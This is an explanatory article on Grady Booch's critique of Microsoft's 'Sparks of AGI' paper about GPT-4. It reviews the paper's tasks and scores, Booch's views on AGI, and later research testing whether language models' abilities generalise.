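# Grady Booch's Critique of Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" Paper

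## What did the Microsoft paper claim, and on what evidence?

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research and thirteen co-authors, argued that GPT-4 could count as a first, unfinished form of artificial general intelligence (AGI). GPT-4 is a large language model from OpenAI, which means it is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. AGI usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do, though no agreed test for it exists. The authors had used an early version of GPT-4 for months before its release. They published the paper, which is about 155 pages long, as a preprint, before independent experts had peer reviewed it.

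The paper's critics include Grady Booch, an American software engineer and IBM Fellow who co-created the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for software diagrams. He objects to the paper's method, its lack of peer review and the marketing role he saw in corporate research of this kind.

### Microsoft's access to GPT-4

Microsoft had invested over a billion dollars in OpenAI, the developer of the model its researchers were studying, according to This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio programme for which several of the paper's authors gave interviews. In September 2022, visitors demonstrated GPT-4 at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research and later an author of the paper, watched the demonstration and worried that the company was putting so much money into the technology. The model correctly answered a school biology exam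 question, then explained its choice in a chain of "because" clauses. Lee did not believe at first that such a system could follow cause and effect. A limited number of employees then got access under secrecy agreements, and a small group of them met every Friday to compare findings because they could discuss the model with nobody else.

AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) reports that the researchers had access to GPT-4 for six months. They used the unrestricted model, from before OpenAI fine-tuned it for the public, and made their observations while working to build GPT-4 into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Deccan Herald, reprinting a New York Times report of May 2023, noted that outside experts could not verify the paper's claims because they never had that version, and that Microsoft described the public model as less powerful than the one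 its researchers had tested.

The contract between the two companies also refers to AGI. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, under the version they agreed in October 2025, well after the paper appeared, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. An expert panel must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft holds rights to "post-AGI" models through 2032.

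### The claim and its definitions

Bubeck and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 belongs with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM to a new group of models that show more general intelligence than earlier AI. They reported that it could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, and that on all these tasks it came "strikingly close to human-level performance". The paper's best-known conclusion was that, given this breadth and depth, one could reasonably regard GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system".

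"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" uses a definition of intelligence that a group of psychologists published in 1994. They defined it as a very general mental capability that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas, learn quickly and learn from experience. The paper's chapters roughly follow that list. Coding and mathematics represent reasoning and abstract thought, while games and the use of software tools represent planning, problem-solving and, to some extent, learning. The paper uses "AGI" to mean a system with these capabilities at the human level.

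"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" qualified its claim in ways that much of the later argument overlooked. The Decoder, an AI news site, quotes the paper's caveat that progress towards AGI did not mean GPT-4 was free of faults, came close to covering the full range of human abilities, or had motives or goals of its own. The article's author concluded that the paper's key message seemed to be the modest claim that GPT-4 shows more general intelligence than older models.

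Bubeck set a similar threshold for AGI in a 2023 interview with a colleague on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*. He considered GPT-4 to be AGI in lower-case letters. To count as AGI in capitals, it would need memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to learn new concepts without retraining. He did not require it to cope with every possible environment or act optimally, since people do neither.

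The size of this claim depends on how one defines AGI. Experts in computer science, cognitive science, policy and ethics often define it differently, and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that this makes announcements about AGI hard to interpret. A stricter standard followed in 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring AGI against the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using a theory of human abilities from the psychology of testing, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Bubeck and colleagues took their definition from psychologists but did not turn it into a similar scale, so their paper contains no threshold that GPT-4 could have failed to reach.

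### Why the authors set benchmarks aside

Machine learning researchers normally compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck gave several reasons in the podcast for not doing so. One was that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the model might already have been trained on the test questions, a problem called data contamination. He cited BIG-bench, a suite of tests from Google. Its makers had put a code in the files so that anyone could tell whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

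He also thought that the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and that exams for people were misleading. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it scored above every human user of the practice website. But interviewers assume that a candidate will remember tomorrow what happened today, so they never test for this ability, which GPT-4 lacked.

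Finally, some abilities cannot be tested by comparing answers with a fixed key. If a model writes a film review that differs from the one in the dataset, its review may be better or worse, and an automatic score cannot show which. The researchers therefore preferred to invent tasks they believed were not online, pose them in ordinary conversation, and follow up on the answers. This reduces the risk that the model had seen the tasks in training, but the results depend on which tasks the researchers thought of and how they interpreted the replies.

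### Three demonstrations

Bubeck thought of the best-known task at night. His small daughter loves unicorns, and he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents. The early version handled only text, so it could draw only by writing code for another program to turn into a picture. The result, as David Kestenbaum describes it for This American Life, was crude but recognisable, with an oval body, four rectangular legs with small square hooves, a mane, an oval head and a yellow triangular horn. Bubeck felt sure that no unicorn in TikZ existed online.

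Bubeck's co-author Ece Kamar at first suspected that the model had memorised a drawing of a unicorn. The researchers then deleted the lines of code for the horn, turned the animal to face the other way, and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to put the horn back. It put the new horn on the head. To do this, the model had to work out from coordinates alone which shape was the head, and simply recalling a stored picture would not have been enough. Bubeck went further and concluded that the model "really understands" what a unicorn is, but this is an interpretation of the drawing and is much harder to test.

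In a second task, the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable manner. ChatGPT, the older system, proposed standing the bottle on a flat surface, balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 proposed using the book as a base and arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, with some space between them, so that they would share the weight. The laptop would go on the eggs with its screen facing down and its keyboard facing up, followed by the bottle, and then the nail on the bottle cap with its point up. Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer". The contrast with ChatGPT is clear, but Bubeck judged the answer by reading it, without a scoring rule.

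The third task, one of the first that the group tried, was to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, in verse. *An Euclidean coincidence* (2023), a blog post, reprints a poem that GPT-4 produced from the same request. It follows the ancient proof of Euclid, which goes like this:

1. Suppose that the primes are finite in number, and list them all: p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
2. Multiply them together and add one, which gives N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1.
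3. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides N.
4. Every whole number greater than 1 has at least one prime factor, so N has one that is missing from the list. This contradicts the assumption that the list was complete.

The poem covers these steps in sixteen lines of loosely rhyming couplets, although it asserts step 3 without mentioning the remainder. Euclid's argument is in many textbooks, and GPT-4's contribution was to fit a valid proof into rhyming verse. This impressed Bubeck, who told a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that his reaction had been "What is going on?"

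In another task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-4 correctly replied that John would still expect to find the cat in the basket, and added unprompted that the box and the basket think nothing. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for a program to estimate a person's risk of diabetes, and for a letter in the voice of Mahatma Gandhi supporting an electron's candidacy for US president.

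### Scores in coding and mathematics

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also includes some quantitative evidence. It reports GPT-4's results on problems from LeetCode, a website that programmers use to practise for job interviews and that checks each solution automatically. *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (Hou and Ji, 2024) presents these results beside those OpenAI published for the same model.

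| Difficulty | Microsoft, one attempt | Microsoft, five attempts | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.2% | 86.2% | 75.6% |
| Medium | 40.0% | 60.0% | 26.3% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 14.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-3.5, the earlier OpenAI model, scored 58%, 18% and 1% in another study. Bubeck and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with LeetCode's acceptance rate for human submissions, but warned that many of those submissions may be copies of published answers. Hou and Ji tested a later release of GPT-4 on their own selection of problems and got 86%, 58% and 15% within five attempts, so the coding figures at least look solid. They are also much less dramatic than the unicorn drawing, since GPT-4 failed six out of seven hard problems even with five attempts.

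Scores on other standard tests vary with who ran them. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists GPT-4 at 82% on it in one row and at 67%, OpenAI's own measurement, in another. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *WizardMath* (2023) gives 42.5% for the original GPT-4. Scores on both tests have since risen. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) records HumanEval scores of around 94% for methods built on GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o, and OpenAI's later model o1 reached 94.8% on MATH.

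"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" reports that GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic depended heavily on the wording of the request. The model often failed when it had to evaluate an expression such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 straight away. When the researchers told it to write down the intermediate steps first, its accuracy rose to 100% for numbers between 1 and 40, and to 90% for numbers between 1 and 200.

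### The limits that the authors reported

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" attributed this result to a failure of planning, the weakness it discussed at most length. GPT-4 produces text one word at a time and cannot revise what it has already written. Bubeck's favourite illustration in the podcast was a simple equation in which the model may change one digit to reach a different total. A person would try the digits one after another before answering. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and, when the digit was wrong, made further mistakes in justifying it. The paper gave a similar explanation for GPT-4's failure to write a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order: the first line has to be chosen with the last in mind.

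GPT-4 also made plain errors in adding two numbers. It kept no memory between sessions, so a user who explained a new software tool one day had to explain it again the next. It also invented facts. When the researchers asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it confidently answered gate C2, but the restaurant was at B3. Bubeck said nobody yet knew how to fix such errors, or whether large language models could be rid of them at all. The model also could not discover anything new. Bubeck thought that proving a theorem beyond human mathematicians would demonstrate this ability unambiguously, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

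"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" suggests that some of these faults may come from next-word prediction itself, and that AI might need a different paradigm to overcome them. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, a critic of the paper, pointed out in a report carried by Deccan Herald that its introduction concedes the approach is subjective and informal and may not meet rigorous scientific standards. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that studying a model like GPT-4 directly was like trying to understand the phases of water by staring at a waterfall, and that the field needed small, controlled experiments.

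## What did Booch object to, and what views lay behind it?

Booch's objections to the paper's method, lack of peer review and role as marketing are known only in outline, not in his own words, and he does not appear to have published a detailed critique. He has said much more about AGI and the AI industry in general. Those statements show why he would doubt the paper's conclusion, but not what he thought of particular tasks, such as drawing a unicorn or stacking eggs.

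Booch's fullest statement of his views dates from early 2023, before the paper appeared. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who doubts that large language models are close to AGI, published a conversation with Booch in *agi will not happen in your lifetime*, as a transcript that both men had approved. The two agree on so much that readers can easily confuse their arguments. When the Sparks paper came out, Marcus called it a press release "masquerading as science" and wrote that its claim would never survive serious peer review. Booch's objections are similar, but Marcus's criticism does not show how Booch reached them.

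### "AGI" as a selling point

The objection about marketing has the most support in Booch's other statements. He already distrusted the term AGI before Microsoft's researchers used it in their title. He told Marcus that it carries "considerable emotional and historic baggage" and is often best used for selling books or naming clickbait articles. He thinks the same of "the singularity", a predicted moment when machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. He avoids the term AGI and prefers to speak of a spectrum of behaviours.

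Booch also complained that funding and corporate interests had drawn attention away from almost everything except transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and GPT-4. He feared that the field was settling for small improvements to a design that would not lead to an artificial mind. If he is right, presenting GPT-4 as an early AGI advertises a product and could also attract still more money to an approach that he considers insufficient.

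Booch works in corporate research himself, so he is unlikely to object to companies doing research in general. In Coconote's *Insights on Software Engineering Evolution*, a podcast transcript, he compares being an IBM Fellow to having tenure, because the company trusts its Fellows to choose their own work. He moved to IBM's research division because he was thinking five to ten years ahead rather than about the next quarter.

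He also has a history with Microsoft, which he described in a podcast interview, Oxide and Friends' *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch* (2026). Microsoft had bid for Rational Software, which Booch founded with two classmates, but IBM bought it in 2003. A couple of months later, Bill Gates offered Booch his own job as Microsoft's chief architect. Booch turned it down and told Gates that the company was "very dysfunctional". He knows Microsoft better than most of the paper's critics do, but he also works for a competitor.

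### What should count as intelligence

The conversation with Marcus also suggests what Booch would want from a test of AGI. He likes the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Booch said that an AI can learn to play many video games but cannot yet decide to apply those skills somewhere completely different. His examples were controlling a crane in a shipyard, finding its way through New York to go shopping, and making a meal in a kitchen it has never seen.

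Bubeck did not require AGI to cope with every possible environment, so he and Booch disagree about what AGI is. Booch could accept that GPT-4 drew a unicorn, proved a theorem in verse and passed a mock job interview, and still deny that these results show general intelligence in his sense, because a person set each task and the model worked only in text.

Booch's own standard is hard to apply. He treats intelligence, meaning reasoning and learning, as only the first stage of a spectrum. Consciousness and self-consciousness come next, and he links them to memory and to having theories of the world, of others and of oneself. Sentience and sapience complete the spectrum, which as a whole he calls a synthetic mind. Marcus replied that he saw no clear criteria for sentience and did not think AGI needed it. The computer in *Star Trek* would be enough for him, because it is flexible, resourceful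 and reliable whether or not it feels anything. He also told Booch that Booch had not fully defined his terms. The complaint is fair, because Booch, like the Sparks paper, sets no clear threshold, and he describes no test that would show a machine had reached the upper stages of his spectrum.

### Architecture as the missing piece

Booch told Marcus that the mind is computable and that people will probably build a synthetic one some day. He objects to the belief that larger models and more data will be enough to build one. He said that researchers still needed to work on planning, decision making, goals, the choice of actions, and metacognition, a system's ability to monitor its own thinking. He expected interesting progress on all of these within a decade.

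Booch thinks the harder problem is joining the parts together. He called this "a problem of architecture", not of scale or hardware. In software, architecture means the major design decisions that shape a system and are hard to change later. Booch quoted Allen Newell, a founder of AI, who said in 1990 that an explanation of the mind had to include the details of how the gears and pistons work.

Booch had studied many proposals for a complete artificial mind, including Soar and ACT-R, two long-running research projects that model human thought. He had also worked on his own design, called Self, which combines Marvin Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of simple agents, Rodney Brooks's method of controlling robots through layers of simple behaviours, and Douglas Hofstadter's "strange loops", in which a system refers back to itself. He said that everyone who works on such designs believes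 they have found the right one, and that there always turns out to be much more to do. He admitted that he might be biased, since a systems architect is likely to see a lack of architecture everywhere.

This argument applies to the gaps in planning and memory that "Sparks" reported. If Booch is right about architecture, it is wrong to call GPT-4 an early version of AGI. A model without planning or lasting memory may be a useful component of a future mind, but nobody yet knows how to build the rest or how to connect it. The two sides agree about most of what GPT-4 lacked in 2023 but disagree about whether developers could add it to the existing design.

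### How far away AGI is

Booch predicted that AGI was "a few generations" away, while Marcus thought it quite possible before the end of this century. They had the conversation because Marcus disagreed with Booch's tweet making that prediction.

Booch, who studies the history of computing, based part of his case on earlier researchers who had each expected to reach machine intelligence by a favourite method. Norbert Wiener looked to analogue mechanisms, Herbert Simon and Newell to formal logic, and Edward Feigenbaum to encoding expert knowledge. Booch saw the faith in data and graphics processors as the latest example. He was also annoyed when Marcus called the remaining work "mostly a matter of software", because large software projects so often take longer than expected. He cited self-driving cars and the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service. In Coconote's transcript of the podcast,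 he says the tax authority has been trying to modernise its systems since the 1960s and still runs code from that period on layers of emulators.

Booch also said that scientists have mapped the entire neural network of a common worm but have not produced a working artificial worm from it. He added that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to human beings, and he did not think engineers could do the same in a few decades.

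Marcus answered that science can move quickly after a long period without progress, once somebody has the right idea. Oswald Avery showed in 1944 that genes consist of DNA, not protein. Researchers found the structure of DNA in 1953, understood the basics of how genes work by the 1960s, and had a method of copying DNA in the laboratory by 1983, just under 40 years after Avery's discovery. New ideas in AI spread even faster, because researchers can test them on computers at once. Marcus said he would still win the argument if AGI needed seven more discoveries and they arrived once a decade.

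Neither Booch nor Marcus had a way to calculate when AGI would arrive. The history Booch cited shows that confident predictions of AGI have failed before, which is a good reason to examine the next one carefully, but it does not show how much work remains. The comparison with evolution is weaker still, because engineers can copy a good design instead of waiting for it to arise by chance. Booch said he would be delighted to be wrong about the timing and offered to buy Marcus an extra large pizza if he was. His doubts about the Sparks paper do not depend on the forecast, since GPT-4 could have been a poor example of AGI even if AGI arrives soon.

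### The pause letter

Booch also signed an open letter that used the Sparks paper as evidence. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter claims that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and a note to this claim cites the Sparks paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Both documents came from companies with a commercial interest in the model.

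Booch's signature on the letter conflicts somewhat with his critique on this point, because if the Sparks paper is poor evidence, the letter's claim about general tasks loses half of its listed support. The letter's first note also cites *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Booch told Oxide and Friends that the book had annoyed him so much that he answered it in a TED talk.

But the case for a pause does not depend on GPT-4 being close to AGI. The Future of Life Institute also argued that even the creators of these systems could not understand, predict or reliably control them. That would be a reason for caution with a widely used but unreliable system, and Booch thought ChatGPT was unreliable. He told Marcus that it "demonstrably produces bullshit at scale". The letter's demand for safety rules audited by independent outside experts also fits well with a complaint about missing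 peer review.

Booch's conversation with Marcus suggests other reasons the letter might have appealed to him. He said that the sudden arrival of a synthetic intelligence would frighten him, because society was not prepared for it. He asked what power and rights individuals would have in the shadow of the "metacorporation" that would no doubt have built it, whether people would treat such minds as slaves, and whether it would widen the gap between rich and poor. He concluded that technologists should be only one voice among many in these decisions. The letter similarly says that "unelected tech leaders" should not make them.

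Many signatories had reservations. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause. Most of them wanted to draw the attention of developers, regulators or the public to the speed of AI development. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

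One respondent, Chuck Anderson, a machine learning researcher at Colorado State University, shared Booch's concern about peer review. He told Struckman and Kupiec that insufficiently reviewed publications and the popular press had led people to misunderstand what AI could do. The sample is small and may not be typical, so it cannot establish Booch's own motives, but it does show that people could sign the letter without accepting all of its evidence. Booch's signature is therefore compatible with his critique, even though the letter gave the Sparks paper a prominence that he presumably did not welcome.

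### Booch's later statements

Booch's opinion of the AI industry has not softened since. In a November 2025 Bluesky post, Booch (2025) wrote that "any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift", a play on Arthur C. Clarke's line about technology and magic. In the February 2026 interview with Oxide and Friends, he repeated almost word for word his remark to Marcus that the singularity's main value is for clickbait and selling books.

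According to the published summary of the episode, he also criticised Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic for claiming that software engineering is dead and for overstating what AI can do, and he regarded Amodei's account as self-serving. This criticism is similar to his objection about marketing, but it concerned company leaders and the future of programming jobs, not a research paper.

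He still described large language models harshly, calling them "unreliable narrators" at best. He also said their architecture makes them incapable of abductive reasoning, or working out the best explanation for a set of facts, as a doctor does when diagnosing an illness from its symptoms. He allowed that they can do induction and deduction, but thought they have no theory of the world from which to build an explanation. In early 2023 he had told Marcus that software would make astonishing progress in all three kinds of reasoning over the next few decades, so his 2026 claim applies to language models, not to AI in general. The claim concerns how the models work inside, and he did not say what a model would have to do to prove him wrong.

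His emphasis did change. In 2023 he spoke at length about the arrival of a superior intelligence. In 2026 he told Oxide and Friends that superintelligence did not worry him, and that he feared billionaires who wanted to use AI to increase their own power. He had also become more positive about language models as tools. According to the episode's summary, he compared them to compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Like compilers, they let programmers work at a higher level and produce more software, though he thinks they need guidance from experienced engineers. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, describes another interview in which he argued that software engineering was entering a new golden age and would not disappear. Booch can hold this view without changing his mind about AGI, since a tool can be extremely useful, as compilers are, without being intelligent.

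## Could the paper's method support its claim?

Booch has not explained in detail what he found wrong with the paper's method, so the fairest test of his objection is to follow the paper's own argument. Bubeck and colleagues found that GPT-4 succeeded at many varied tasks that they believed were new to it. They inferred that it has general abilities and does not just repeat remembered answers, and they concluded that one could reasonably call it an early AGI. This argument holds only if the tasks really were new, the printed answers are typical of GPT-4's output, its success carries over to similar tasks that nobody tried, and "early AGI" is defined in a way that GPT-4 could have failed to meet.

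### Were the tasks new?

The risk of data contamination gave Microsoft's researchers a good reason to invent their own tasks. Results from Codeforces, a programming contest website, suggest that the risk is real. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) compared GPT-4's performance on older and newer Codeforces problems and found that it did much worse on those that appeared after September 2021, the cutoff for its training data. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, raised the same worry about the exam results that OpenAI published for GPT-4, including its high score on the bar exam.

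To test GPT-4's coding, Bubeck and colleagues used 100 LeetCode problems posted after 8 October 2022, by which time the model had finished its main training on text. This made it less likely that GPT-4 had seen the problems in training, but didn't rule it out, because LeetCode problems are often interview questions that people have already discussed elsewhere.

A task can also have new wording but a familiar structure. The story of John, Mark and the cat follows a standard psychological test of whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on such tests and outperformed them on tests of irony. But the published tests were probably in its training data, and language models sometimes fail reworded versions.

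The unicorn drawing is better evidence, because GPT-4 also put the missing horn back on an altered version. But the internet has many descriptions of unicorns and plenty of code for drawing other things. Judging how far GPT-4 went beyond that material would require inspecting its training data, which only OpenAI could do. Marcus concluded that the scientific community had to take the paper's central claim on faith.

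### How often did GPT-4 succeed?

GPT-4's replies vary from one try to the next, so a printed answer shows that the model could produce it once, but not how often it would.

A hypothetical model that solves a task 60% of the time has a 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) of failing three independent tries in a row, so researchers who try three times will see at least one success 93.6% of the time. If they print only the best answer, readers cannot tell this model from one that never fails. Even a model that solves the task 20% of the time would succeed at least once in three tries 48.8% of the time.

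Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on a set of very hard mathematics problems with unpublished answers, gives a real example of how a second attempt can raise a score. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 of the problems twice and solved six (13%) each time, but not all the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either attempt succeeded raises the score to eight (17%). Epoch AI published both figures, so readers can see what the second attempt added.

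Microsoft's researchers reported many of GPT-4's failures, and nothing suggests that they hid any. For LeetCode, they gave separate scores for one attempt and for five. But they chose the demonstrations that made the paper famous, such as the unicorn and the stack of eggs, and did not give a success rate for them. They also marked many of the answers themselves. They called one of GPT-4's mathematical proofs correct although it leaves out a key step, the fact that x² + y² is never less than 2xy, and writes one variable where it needs another. A reader can repair the proof, but a strict examiner might not have given it full marks.

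### Could outsiders repeat the tests?

Outsiders could test only the public version of GPT-4, and a failure by that version does not prove that the earlier one would have failed too.

The public version was also hard to study. In *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?* (2023), researchers asked GPT-4 to design neural networks and got varying answers even with its temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. They could not see what OpenAI's software did to their requests, or whether it changed during an experiment. They also could not rule out contamination, though they noted that earlier studies had often found that it had a fairly small effect on scores.

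Marcus passed on another concern from his colleague Ernie Davis, who had told him that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a task a researcher had invented and tried on the public model might no longer be new to the next version. Outsiders could still usefully test the public model by giving it the same kinds of task many times, changing the details, and seeing whether it kept succeeding.

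### What happened when others changed the tasks?

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models do well and changed the rules. For example, they asked for addition in base 9 instead of base 10, used a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well under the new rules. GPT-4 did consistently worse, though still better than chance on most tasks. Simple control questions showed that it had usually understood the change.

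One of the 11 tasks was to draw objects, including unicorns, with code. When asked to draw objects upside down or on their side, GPT-4 often left a house or a penguin upright, and it struggled to produce a meaningful unicorn or cake. It could do more than recall a stored picture, as the experiment with the horn suggested, but its grasp of the shape was fragile. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. They admitted that some of the altered tasks might be inherently harder, and that people might also do worse on them with little time.

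GPT-4's accuracy can change a great deal even when the problem stays the same. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), also of Microsoft Research, asked GPT-4 how often the word "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words. They ran each version 500 times. GPT-4 was right 48% of the time when the question came before the list, and 76% of the time when the list came first. When they kept the first wording but replaced "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra", its accuracy fell to 30%. With 500 trials, the random error in each score is only about four percentage points. Ball and colleagues warn against assuming that a test would give the same result with different words.

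GPT-4 has trouble with counting in other ways too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A person who can count to 30 can also count to 29, so an examiner can learn much more from one correct answer by a person than from one by GPT-4.

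*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 planning problems about rearranging stacks of blocks, and GPT-4 solved 210. When the researchers replaced the names in the problems with misleading words, without changing the logic, it solved one, and with random names it solved none. This suggests that GPT-4 had relied on familiar words about blocks and stacking, which is a reason to be careful with its sensible answer about the book, the eggs and the laptop.

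But a failure on an altered task can also mislead. Critics had found that GPT-4 did badly at puzzles about patterns in strings of letters when they shuffled the alphabet. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code to count positions in the new alphabet. It had understood the puzzles but could not count reliably. Together, these experiments support the view that some of GPT-4's abilities carried over to new tasks. They also show that the abilities were much more uneven than a collection of good answers would suggest.

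### Patterns that look like understanding

*Position*, a 2024 paper by Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues at the International Conference on Machine Learning, criticised a different kind of evidence for AGI. Its main target was a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the locations of places from the activity inside a language model, Llama-2. They used a linear probe, a simple statistical formula for predicting an outside fact from the numbers inside a network. Many people took the result as a sign that the model had learned a map of the world.

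Altmeyer and colleagues showed that much simpler systems can produce similar patterns. They fed data about places, including blurred coordinates and many random numbers, into a small, untrained neural network. A probe could still put the places roughly where they belong on a map, because the information was already in the input. They also applied principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, to interest rates on US government bonds. Although this method does not understand economics, the two main patterns it extracted closely followed the average level of the rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates.

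In another experiment, Altmeyer and colleagues used a small language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements from the US central bank. Probes of this model could predict inflation to some extent, though not clearly better than a simple forecast from past figures. They then gave the model made-up sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds. The probe predicted higher inflation for more birds and lower inflation for fewer, although the effect was weaker than for sentences about prices. Its predictions evidently relied on words and phrases that go with inflation, not on any understanding of what prices are.

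These experiments show that a meaningful pattern inside a model is not enough to prove understanding. We can conclude much less from them about GPT-4, which Altmeyer and colleagues did not test. Bubeck and colleagues judged GPT-4 by its answers rather than its internal activity, and an untrained network cannot write a proof in verse or work out where a horn belongs.

Altmeyer and colleagues advise researchers to start by assuming that a model is only combining features of its training data, and to look for results that this assumption cannot explain. Microsoft's comparison of GPT-4 with ChatGPT does not do this. It shows that GPT-4 was better, but a model can improve either by learning more patterns or by becoming more general.

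### A definition that GPT-4 could not fail

Even if GPT-4 had fairly general abilities, whether it was an early AGI would depend on the definition, and the paper's wording is loose. Marcus asked whether a calculator or Apple's assistant Siri could also count as an early and incomplete AGI. The comparison is partly unfair, because neither comes close to GPT-4's range, but he is right that the word "incomplete" makes the claim very hard to refute. GPT-4 could not plan well or retain memories between sessions, and the authors could count both failures as things an early AGI still lacks.

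A stricter list of requirements would have given a clearer answer. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, expects an AGI to be general, adaptable and creative, to have common sense, and to remember earlier problems so it does not repeat its mistakes. "Sparks" itself reports that GPT-4 fails the last requirement.

The best defence of the paper is that it was exploratory, as its title says. When a new kind of system appears, researchers may need to try many things before they know what to measure, and this work was fruitful. Wu and colleagues cited the paper's drawings when they designed their own drawing test, and the planning failures that Bubeck's team described soon appeared in larger experiments. Such exploration can support the modest claim that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models, but the claim about AGI also needed a definition and a measurement.

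### Does later progress rescue the claim?

Language models have improved enormously since 2023, and some of the paper's critics underestimated them. A year after the paper appeared, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that models like GPT-4 would never be able to plan, however large they became. Planning means simulating the effects of an action in advance, and he thought language models couldn't do this because information passes through them in only one direction. A reader replied that each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so it can work through a plan in writing.

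The reader was right. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 97.8% of the same kind of block problems and 52.8% when the names were different. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) then compared language models with specialised planning software on 360 new and much harder problems.

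| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best specialised planner | 234 | 234 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a familiar type of problem behind the random names, so memory may have helped it. But on the four types it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with the random names than with the original ones.

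Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with 13% for GPT-5 Pro. Contamination is possible, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used, along with their solutions. But it cannot explain the proof OpenAI published in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, because there was no published answer to memorise. According to OpenAI, a model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Bubeck had said that GPT-4 could not make this kind of discovery.

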